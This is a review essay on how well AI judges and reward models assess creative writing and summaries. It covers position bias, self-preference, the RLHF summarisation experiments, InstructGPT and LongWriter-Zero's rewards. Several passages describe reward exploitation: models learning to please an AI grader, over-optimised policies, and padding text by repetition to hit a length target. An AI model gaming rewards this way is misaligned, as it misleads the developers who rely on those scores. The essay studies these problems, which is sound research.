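Among the prompted judges that Ying and colleagues tested, models that reason at length did no better than those that don't. This is evidence against their suggestion, based on the success of RM-R1, that a model has to reason about a text before it can judge it. RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons first, scored 44.7% in a rerun of the benchmark in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

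*RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to different stylistic preferences, found the opposite ranking on writing, with a score-only model reaching 67.7% and a generative one 62.4%. The writing responses averaged 1,454 tokens, and the study suggests that differences in format and phrasing across long texts distract generative models from the target style. So neither type is reliably better, and a reward model's training data may matter more than whether it writes out its reasons.

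*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it trained both types on the same stories. The team collected short stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and used readers' upvotes as the human judgement. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those whose vote counts clearly differed. The story with more votes also had to be the newer one, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until it was longer about as often as it was shorter. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

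The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Two models trained on the Reddit pairs, a score-only reward model and a generative one that output its choice without reasons, both reached 78%. A version of the generative model trained to write out its reasoning first reached 72%. It was trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which itself scored 70% on the test, so the drop may reflect the quality of those explanations as much as the effect of reasoning in general.

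Careful filtering helped more than extra data. Small reward models trained on much larger sets of Reddit pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy when the pairing ignored posting times. When the pairing accounted for posting times but didn't balance story lengths, accuracy reached 70%, and the reward model's scores strongly favored the longer story.

### What carries over to other stories

Judges score much higher on LitBench than on WritingPreferenceBench, but that doesn't show they can judge fiction well, because LitBench's comparisons are probably easier. Amateurs of very different ability wrote its stories, which come from Reddit, and each label combines the votes of many readers. The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench come from capable models, and the labels come from three annotators.

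For RLHF, it matters more whether a reward model trained on Reddit stories can choose between new stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers who compared the two preferred the one rated best 56.4% of the time, a small margin given that the pair were the top and bottom of 64 stories. In the first version of the paper, Fein and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance on the new stories.

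The reward model did no better on tests built by others. On five sets of writing comparisons, mostly involving edited or AI-written text, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and it was below 54% on four of them. One reason may be that the model had learned the taste of a particular Reddit forum. The team found that stories with wit, dark humour or a character's inner thoughts tended to win there, while stories with sustained first-person narration tended to do worse. The forum's readers may really have these preferences, but that gives a novelist no reason to avoid the first person.

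### Long texts and position bias

Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which uses texts that average about 9,250 tokens. Its 1,944 cases cover research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of analysis, all with expert judgements. The team tested eight judge configurations, with and without scoring criteria and reference material where the task allowed it. Across all 32 combinations, accuracy averaged 56%, and the best reached 67%. Some parts of the benchmark count a missed tie or a failure to answer as an error, so a judge can score below 50% there without being worse than guessing.

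Accuracy fell with length on some tasks but not on creative writing, so length alone didn't explain the errors. Judges also gave credit for appearing thorough. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response discussed related topics for about 12,000 tokens but addressed the question in only a few sentences. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

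Written criteria helped judges assess research reports, raising average accuracy on one set from 55% to 71%, but made almost no difference to most judges on creative writing. Judges can use a list of criteria to check whether a report covers its subject, but when told to look for originality, they still have to decide what is original.

The creative-writing cases are a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which exposes position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever text comes first or second. If a judge picks the same slot both times, its choice of text has changed even though the texts haven't. Averaged over the two orders, such a pair counts as half right. If a share f of verdicts change in this way, then

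accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) × a

where a is the accuracy on the pairs where the verdict held. The last column below is calculated from this formula, on the assumption that judges never declared a tie or failed to answer.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed with order | Accuracy where the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
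| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |

Kimi-K2.6 is the most consistent judge in the table but one of the least accurate, so a consistent verdict isn't necessarily a good one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changes its verdict on most pairs when the two texts are swapped, but the verdicts it keeps are correct about 72% of the time. Discarding verdicts that change with the order therefore improves some judges much more than others.

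Uncorrected position bias can make one model look much better than an equally good one. Suppose a judge with GPT-4o-mini's position bias compares two equally good models, and the new model's text always appears in the position the judge favours. The new model wins the 79% of pairs where position decides the result and half of the rest, for a win rate of about 89%. Showing the judge every pair in both orders brings the win rate back to 50%.

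### Judges that favour AI-written text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or a closely related model. It is harder to remove than position bias, because nobody can change a text's author without changing the text. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of AI models that critique one another's stories, gives a possible example. The AI judge scored GPT-4o's stories highest, but they did less well on rule-based measures of novelty. The paper suggests self-preference as the cause, because the writer and the judge came from the same model family. GPT-4o's stories could also have been better in ways that the novelty measures miss.

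The preference can extend to AI-written text in general. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without telling the raters who had written them. Unlike the human raters, the AI judge systematically favoured the AI-written stories. On some aspects it gave every AI-written story the same score, whichever model wrote it, so a developer couldn't use those scores to tell which model writes better.

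*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found a similar preference in more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote sections of academic papers, then judged their own and each other's versions against the sections that human experts had published. The AI judges favoured the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judging method. The study assumes the published section is better, and some readers might disagree. Still, a developer who used such a judge to train a model to write like an expert would be training it in the wrong direction. When the researchers adjusted the scoring criteria on a training set of expert sections, the human text scored higher under the revised criteria, even on papers outside that set.

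One explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the same model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote stories for ten prompts and then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

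To measure predictability, another model read each story and recorded the probability it gave each token based on the text before it. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, and a story's score is its average surprise. When the other family's base model read Zephyr's stories, their score fell from 2.11 to 1.58 after SFT and stayed near that level after DPO. The drop after SFT means the typical probability of a token rose from about 12% to 21%. OLMo-2's stories became 7–9% less surprising.

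The judges changed much less. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the probability each judge gave to answering "A" or "B", averaged it over both orders, and estimated how much it depended on the difference in predictability, holding length fixed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The estimate is uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but an increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely, even for pairs that differed a lot in predictability.

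Training had larger effects on how the judges responded to story length and order. When the judges were asked which story was more creative, a story twice as long as its rival gained about 7 percentage points with the final OLMo-2 judge and almost nothing with the base model. For Zephyr, the gain rose from about 8 points to 14. Swapping the order of the stories shifted the final OLMo-2 judge's probabilities by an average of 37 points, up from 15 for the base model, and Zephyr's by 21, also up from 15. When asked instead which story was better, OLMo-2's judges increasingly favoured the shorter one, while Zephyr's still moved towards the longer one.

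The trained judges also failed a basic check when asked which of two stories was more creative. The researchers paired each story with a copy whose words they had put in random order. Both base models usually preferred the real story, but no judge did so reliably after training, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that the SFT model took "creative" to mean merely unusual. Every judge passed when asked which story was "better" instead. A team that uses a small judge could run the same check in a few minutes before trusting its scores.

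These results make it less likely that post-training by itself gives small judges a strong preference for predictable prose. They don't rule out self-preference, because no judge evaluated stories from its own model family. They also don't conflict with larger judges' preference for AI text over human text, since every story in the main experiment was AI-written.

### Training and grading with related judges

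Many papers on writing use an AI stand-in for readers twice, first as the reward during training and again to grade the result. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trained several models on a learned reward for writing. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 7.4 points on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks from professional and creative fields, while the newer Qwen3-8B gained 1.3. *UniCreative* (2026) trained on a generative reward model that compares pairs of texts, and also reports WritingBench scores. Fein and colleagues point out that WritingBench assumes a prompted AI judge is reliable. The gains show that the models got better at earning high scores from an AI grader, but readers may or may not notice the difference, depending on which mistakes that grader makes.

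A judge's random mistakes make a real improvement look smaller, as does disagreement between human raters. Suppose a judge picks the text readers prefer 60% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to which model wrote the text. Even if readers preferred the new model every time, the model's win rate with this judge would be only 60%. If a judge with that accuracy gives the new model a win rate of 80%, either these pairs are much easier to judge than the ones used to test it, or the judge systematically favors something in the new model's style.

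When the training reward and the grader come from related judges, the main risk is that they share systematic mistakes. If both give higher scores to long, orderly, AI-sounding prose, training will produce more of it and the grader will score the change as an improvement. A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether the reward and the grader are wrong about the same texts.

Using a grader from another family helps reduce self-preference. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with their generative reward model, which was built on Google's Gemma 3, and used GPT-5.5 as the grader. The Qwen model's score on a set of creative-writing prompts rose from 15.2 to 21.4. But in the academic-writing test, Claude and GPT models both favored AI text, so switching families won't remove every bias they share. According to earlier work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, several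 small judges from different families can agree with human raters more closely than one large judge does. Researchers can also correct for length by estimating what the win rate would be if the texts were equally long.

Reward models and AI judges do not replace tests with readers. Fein and colleagues needed only 46 crowd workers to show that a reward model with 78% accuracy on old stories had a much smaller advantage on new ones. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs also does not show what happens once a model trains against the reward and starts to produce texts unlike those in the set. *UniCreative* argues that comparing texts in pairs makes a reward harder to exploit, and in 2026 researchers began testing how well generative reward models hold up when models train against them.

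### Newer judges

Newer AI judges still often disagree with readers about creative writing. On the WritingPreferenceBench pairs included in LongJudgeBench, judges including several 2026 models scored between 51% and 64%, within the range of the 2025 models on the full WritingPreferenceBench. General ability was a poor predictor of these scores, as the relatively small Qwen3-32B beat GPT-5.2 by 9 to 11 points.

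Reward models show a similar gap between writing and other tasks. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared six reward models that anyone can download. The best scored 83% on RM-Bench, a general test, but only 63% on LitBench and 57% on a set of writing comparisons from Arena. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model that scored 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench scored 65% on LitBench and 59% on the Arena pairs. Their own method, which learned from 12,000 human critiques, raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 67% to 70% on LitBench and from 60% to 65% on the Arena pairs.

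These tests don't cover the models that led Arena's creative-writing ranking in November 2026, which may judge better than earlier models. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far more capable than the judges of 2025, still preferred AI-written sections to expert ones. In that study, examples of expert writing changed the same judges' verdicts.

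## Summaries: gains over supervised training and human references

Summaries provide the clearest evidence that RLHF can improve writing, because they are quick to read, raters can check them against the source, and researchers have compared feedback-trained models with supervised models of the same size. In the best-known experiment, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that people preferred an RLHF model's summaries to those written by a supervised model or by humans. Later studies support the gain over supervised models better than the gain over humans, because the human summaries in the early tests were often poor.

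### The 2020 experiment

The team started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". They removed duplicates, posts over 512 tokens and posts from forums that a general reader might not understand, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships. The Reddit users' summaries served as the human references.

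The supervised models learned to imitate these references. A perfect imitator would win about half of its comparisons with them, so imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far above 50%. To go further, the team collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries over several rounds. They trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, then used it to train policies that produced summaries for later rounds.

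The feedback models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and each started from a supervised model. In the final evaluation, every model generated summaries at temperature 0, so differences in temperature can't explain the results.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was about 70%.

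In one of the team's examples, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring, but leaves out that this is his first date. The feedback model's summary includes that, along with the bike ride there and his nerves, in 28 words compared with the supervised model's 25.

Labelers scored the models trained on human feedback above the supervised ones for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. They gave an overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the human-written references. All the models scored well on coherence, so there was little room to make the summaries more readable, and most of the improvement came from better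 choices about what to include.

The feedback model also copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model did, so its win didn't come from copying, which was the problem in the 2019 project. Measured by pairs of adjacent words, 46% of its text matched the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

### How much of the gain came from length

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the references, and a longer summary can cover more. To estimate the effect, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. It has this form:

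log-odds that A beats B = a(A) − a(B) + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here a(A) and a(B) are the strengths of the two models, and c is the effect of length. When two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, so the expected win rate depends only on the strengths. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, that win rate was about 65%, 5 points below the raw figure. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The feedback model also beat the supervised one when the team compared summaries of similar length.

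The correction for length may remove too much. If a summary is longer because it includes information the reader needs, the regression still attributes part of its success to length. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries, so some of the extra words may have added nothing. Either way, most of the gain over supervised training remains after the correction.

### News articles and better references

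Stiennon and colleagues also tested the Reddit models, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers rated the overall quality of the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
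| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised Reddit model. It scored nearly as high as a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Its training on Reddit posts about relationships therefore carried over to news.

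However, quality rises with length throughout the table. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.38 more points among the supervised Reddit model's summaries and 0.87 more among the feedback model's. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer on average, which would account for 0.18 to 0.42 of the 0.84-point gain and leave at least half of it unexplained by length.

The human references, which came from news sites' bullet points, were also easy to beat. In 20 of 143 comparisons between a reference and the article's first three sentences, labelers strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article.

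In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), raters scored such references below the output of most automatic systems. For a set of BBC articles, the references averaged only 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 means the article supports the summary and 0 means it doesn't.

The team therefore paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 articles in about 50 words each, and compared these with summaries by Instruct Davinci, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT series. Because the model tended to exceed word limits, the team asked it for 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words, close to the writers' 53, and raters liked the two sets about equally.

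That even split came from raters who often disagreed. Their agreement on overall preference was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and individual raters consistently leaned toward either the model or the writers. The summaries differed in style. Passages copied from the article averaged about 12 words in the model's summaries and about 2 in the writers'. One rater who had also written summaries for the study paraphrased heavily in their own but preferred the model's more literal versions 57% of the time.

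Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, affects summary quality more than model size. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, an instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters scored 4.02 out of 5 for coherence, while plain GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 2.65. But plain GPT-3 scored 3.95 once its prompt contained five examples, so its low score was largely due to not recognising the task. The study can't show how much RLHF contributed, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed exactly how it trained the instruction-tuned models.

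### Why ROUGE missed the improvement

For years, researchers scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, the word-overlap measure. In its simplest version, the score is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

Other versions count pairs of adjacent words, or the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "My girlfriend forgot my birthday and I am upset". The summary "My girlfriend forgot my birthday and I am fine" shares eight of nine words and scores 16/18, or 0.89, even though it gets the ending wrong. The summary "Partner didn't remember the day I was born, feeling hurt" is accurate but shares only the word "I", so it scores 2/19, or 0.11.

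When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the same supervised model, the summary that labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. Always picking the longer summary worked just as well. For pairs from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to about 50%.

The models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores on Reddit posts than the supervised models, even though people clearly preferred their summaries. Anyone relying on ROUGE would have concluded that human feedback had made the writing slightly worse. The scores were lower partly because supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the references' wording, and ROUGE measures overlap with that wording. When the researchers used ROUGE to choose the best of n summaries, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than when they used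 a reward model.

Poor references make ROUGE even less useful. Zhang and colleagues ranked the systems on the BBC articles by ROUGE and by human ratings of faithfulness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.27. Systems whose summaries were more like the unfaithful references tended to be rated less faithful. When the team replaced the references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive.

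Researchers still use such scores. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found that different people's summaries of the same paper scored higher against one another on ROUGE than language models' summaries did against a human one. People who summarise the same paper evidently choose similar words, but that doesn't show whether readers would find their summaries more useful than a model's.

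### Would more written examples have worked as well?

The supervised models of 2020 learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models also learned from careful human labeling. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of data quality. A fairer test would have trained a supervised model on written summaries that cost as much to collect as the labels, but the team couldn't afford it.

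Some of the same researchers ran a smaller version of that test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labelers write summaries of passages from novels and compare summaries written by models. They then trained 6-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the labelers' summaries and comparisons.

A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat a supervised model trained on 20,000 written summaries. So once the supervised model was reasonably good, another comparison improved it more than another written summary did.

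Labelers also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. At that rate, 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons take two-thirds as much labor as 20,000 written summaries, and the feedback model still did better.

This makes it unlikely that the 2020 gain came only from spending more on data. But the evidence is a single test, on one kind of passage and one model size, and trained labelers rather than professional writers wrote the summaries.

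### Whole books

Wu and colleagues mainly aimed to summarise entire novels, which average over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the team's program split each book into pieces for the model to summarise. The program then joined these summaries and the model summarised the result, and they repeated these two steps until a single summary remained. Labelers could judge each step without reading the whole book.

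The team tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The feedback models clearly beat the supervised model at 175 billion parameters, but by less at 6 billion. But the feedback models had trained on considerably more data, so the whole-book results don't isolate the method's effect as well as the test on passages does.

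The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labelers' own. The model's summaries often read like a list of events, and some contained mistakes because the model was given only part of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal.

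More feedback of the same kind might not have fixed such errors. Labelers judged each summary against the text the model was given for that step, so a summary could get a good rating and still misrepresent the book.

### Preference and faithfulness to the source

Open models later produced similar gains. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Reddit experiment with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, training each size four times. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human references nearly 80% of the time, but GPT-3.5 was the judge, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% that human judges gave the 2020 model. Larger models generally did better, though two of the smallest were over-optimised and won less than 20% of the time.

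A summary can win such comparisons and still contain errors. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labelers chose between two summaries of a post by a nervous bride. The first included doubts about trying on wedding dresses that she hadn't expressed. The second was accurate but missed her main point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary.

The 2020 labelers rated the feedback models' summaries as more accurate overall than the supervised models'. In a newer study, however, supervised models scored higher on an automatic check. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, scored Reddit summaries with AlignScore, a program that estimates how well a source supports a summary. BART, an older summarisation model, scored 84.9 after supervised training and 73.1 after RLHF.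 The larger GPT-J fell from 89.6 to 81.5.

A Llama 3.2 model's score fell only from 91.4 to 90.2, but it started from Meta's released model, which had already been through preference training. The automatic checks also give conflicting results. On a second check, FactCC, GPT-J's score rose slightly after RLHF, from 30.9 to 34.1, while the other two models' scores fell. RLHF may have made some summaries less faithful, but without human checks it is hard to say by how much.

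Ye and colleagues also trained models for accuracy directly. They generated pairs of nearly identical summaries, kept those where two automatic checks agreed on which was more accurate, and trained on the pairs with DPO. This raised AlignScore to about 94 for all three models. But GPT-4o-mini picked the RLHF models' summaries as better overall in about 57% to 61% of comparisons.

The accuracy-trained models made fewer mistakes, apparently because they left out details that the RLHF summaries included and so had fewer chances to be wrong. The extra detail may be worth the risk for some uses, such as skimming Reddit, but not for others, such as reading a legal document.

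### Recent models against human writers

Human evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on whether language models now summarise better than people. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who had written them. They usually scored the four language models' summaries above the five human ones. Of the four models, GPT-4o wrote the summaries that were most consistent with the source, but also the least coherent and relevant.

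*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a much larger evaluation, found the opposite. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters ranked one human summary and the five models' summaries without knowing which was which. The human summary beat each model's in 66% to 90% of pairings.

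The raters also scored separate qualities from 1 to 5. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on informativeness, meaning how much of the important content they included, and on faithfulness to the source. The models' summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

Source length may explain part of the difference from earlier results. When AI judges scored summaries of scientific papers, the human summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 for the longest third. The freelancers in 2023 summarised ordinary news articles, which contain less information for a summary to miss.

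The comparison also depends on the quality of the human summaries. An editor's synopsis of a novel or an official summary of a law takes far more care than a line at the end of a Reddit post. To check that the models hadn't benefited from seeing the references in training, Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. The human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly in all five sets.

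AI judges agreed with the study's human raters. The same five models, with each one's verdicts on its own summaries excluded, preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of pairings. Other studies, by contrast, have found that AI judges prefer AI-written text. The models still showed slight self-preference. Including their verdicts on their own summaries moved GPT-5.4 from slightly behind the human summaries on coherence to slightly ahead.

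The result for faithfulness depends partly on whether true information that isn't in the source counts as an error. Four automatic methods split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the source and the web. Human summaries were more accurate on average. When the methods could use only the source, human summaries still scored higher on four of the five datasets but lower on the scientific papers. The human summaries of those papers were news stories for general readers, and their writers had added background that was often true but wasn't in the paper.

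To qualify, the study's raters had to agree with an expert's scores on 20 examples, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. The results therefore reflect the taste of readers who judge summaries much as those experts do, and other readers might care more about smooth prose. The study also tested only finished models, so it can't show what RLHF contributed. Their summaries may be better than their supervised versions would produce and still be worse than a careful person's.

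Prompting narrowed the gap slightly. In a smaller test on 120 sources, human summaries beat the models' summaries on informativeness 71% of the time. That rate fell to 66% when the models first listed the source's main claims and the evidence for them. Having the models check and revise a draft lowered the human win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 64%.

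## General writing requests and long documents

Summaries are a small share of what people ask language models to write. InstructGPT, in 2022, was the first broad test of RLHF on everyday requests. Labellers preferred its output to a supervised model's about 73% of the time. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write documents of thousands of words. Most of the evidence for these newer models comes from AI judges, and many of the models learn from rewards that involve no human choices.

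### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with SFT on answers written by labellers, then with RLHF on the labellers' rankings of model outputs. Nearly half of the requests used for the rankings were for new text, and only about 4% were for summaries. The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

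| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' answers | 73.4% (±2) |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0, a similar collection | 79% (±4) |

The 73.4% figure comes closest to isolating RLHF, because both models had learned from labellers' answers but only InstructGPT had also learned from their rankings. The match isn't perfect, because InstructGPT also kept training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, though this barely changed labellers' preferences. The SFT model had a small advantage because the team used the reward model to choose its best version.

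InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% understates how often it wrote the better text, because labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Under the earlier simple model of rater agreement, a system that always wrote the better text would win about 84% of votes. By the same model, InstructGPT wrote the better text for roughly 85% of prompts. The estimate is rough because raters agree more often when two texts differ a lot.

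The FLAN and T0 results show how much the choice of examples matters in supervised training. Both models were trained on about a million examples, many of them classification tasks or short questions with known answers. Labellers preferred the SFT model to both, though it was trained on answers to only about 13,000 prompts, which were similar to the ones customers typed.

The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the compute needed to train GPT-3. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

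Much of InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 came from treating a prompt as a request. One prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more story assignments. InstructGPT writes the story, but includes the Roman forum among the places the frog visits in Greece.

Labellers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit instructions, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That difference includes the effect of SFT as well as RLHF.

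Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the human preferences used to train it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. InstructGPT also did worse when a request contained several constraints, as requests for longer documents often do.

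### Why supervised training struggles with long documents

A model fine-tuned on short examples tends to write short texts. During SFT it learns to predict where a text ends just as it learns to predict any other token, so if nearly every example stops within a few hundred words, the model learns to stop there too. Even a small chance of stopping after each paragraph makes long texts rare. A model with a 10% chance of stopping after any given paragraph will write 30 or more paragraphs only about 5% of the time. Asking for 5,000 words may make an early stop less likely, but the fine-tuning data contains few examples of what should follow such a request.

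The obvious remedy is to train models on longer examples. These are expensive for people to write, so developers often have language models generate them. LongWriter, an earlier system, was trained on such synthetic documents and could write more than 10,000 words.

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to this approach. First, the models that write the examples limit how good and varied those examples can be. Second, next-token training gives no direct signal about the whole text. The loss adds up separate predictions, so a chapter that contradicts an earlier one may raise it no more than a few unusual words would.

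Fine-tuning on long human-written examples can also make a model's writing worse. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, on 1,388 stories from published anthologies. GPT-5.4 then graded the model's stories on a scale where human-written stories averaged 68.7. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 18.5 to −60.6, and its stories ran far past the requested length. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised the score to about 50. The team ran each method once, so a better-tuned supervised run might have lowered the score less.

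### How LongWriter-Zero learns

Wu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. They took English and Chinese requests from two large collections of chatbot conversations and kept those that another model, QwQ-32B, judged to need long, high-quality answers. For each request, the model in training writes a group of texts of up to 14,000 tokens, and three rewards apply to each text:

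- The length reward is 1 if the text falls within a range that QwQ-32B predicts from the request. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. A shorter text earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words earn 0.5. Above the range, the reward falls steadily as the text gets longer.
- The writing reward comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B, which learned from pairs of texts that people had labelled. It covers qualities such as fluency, coherence and helpfulness, but not detailed factual accuracy.
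- The format reward checks that the output consists of one planning section followed by one finished text, and it penalises repetition. Without that penalty, a model could reach the target length by writing almost the same paragraph over and over.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each text with the others written for the same request. For each reward r, it calculates

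advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four texts receive writing rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes texts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Wu and colleagues calculate an advantage for each of the three rewards and average them. This stops the reward with the largest numerical scale from dominating, but it also gives the reward learned from people's choices only a third of the weight. A text that is one standard deviation above average for writing but one below for both length and format has an overall advantage of −0.33, so training will make texts like it less likely.

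The team also removed the KL penalty, although labellers in the InstructGPT experiments had given poor ratings to models trained without it.

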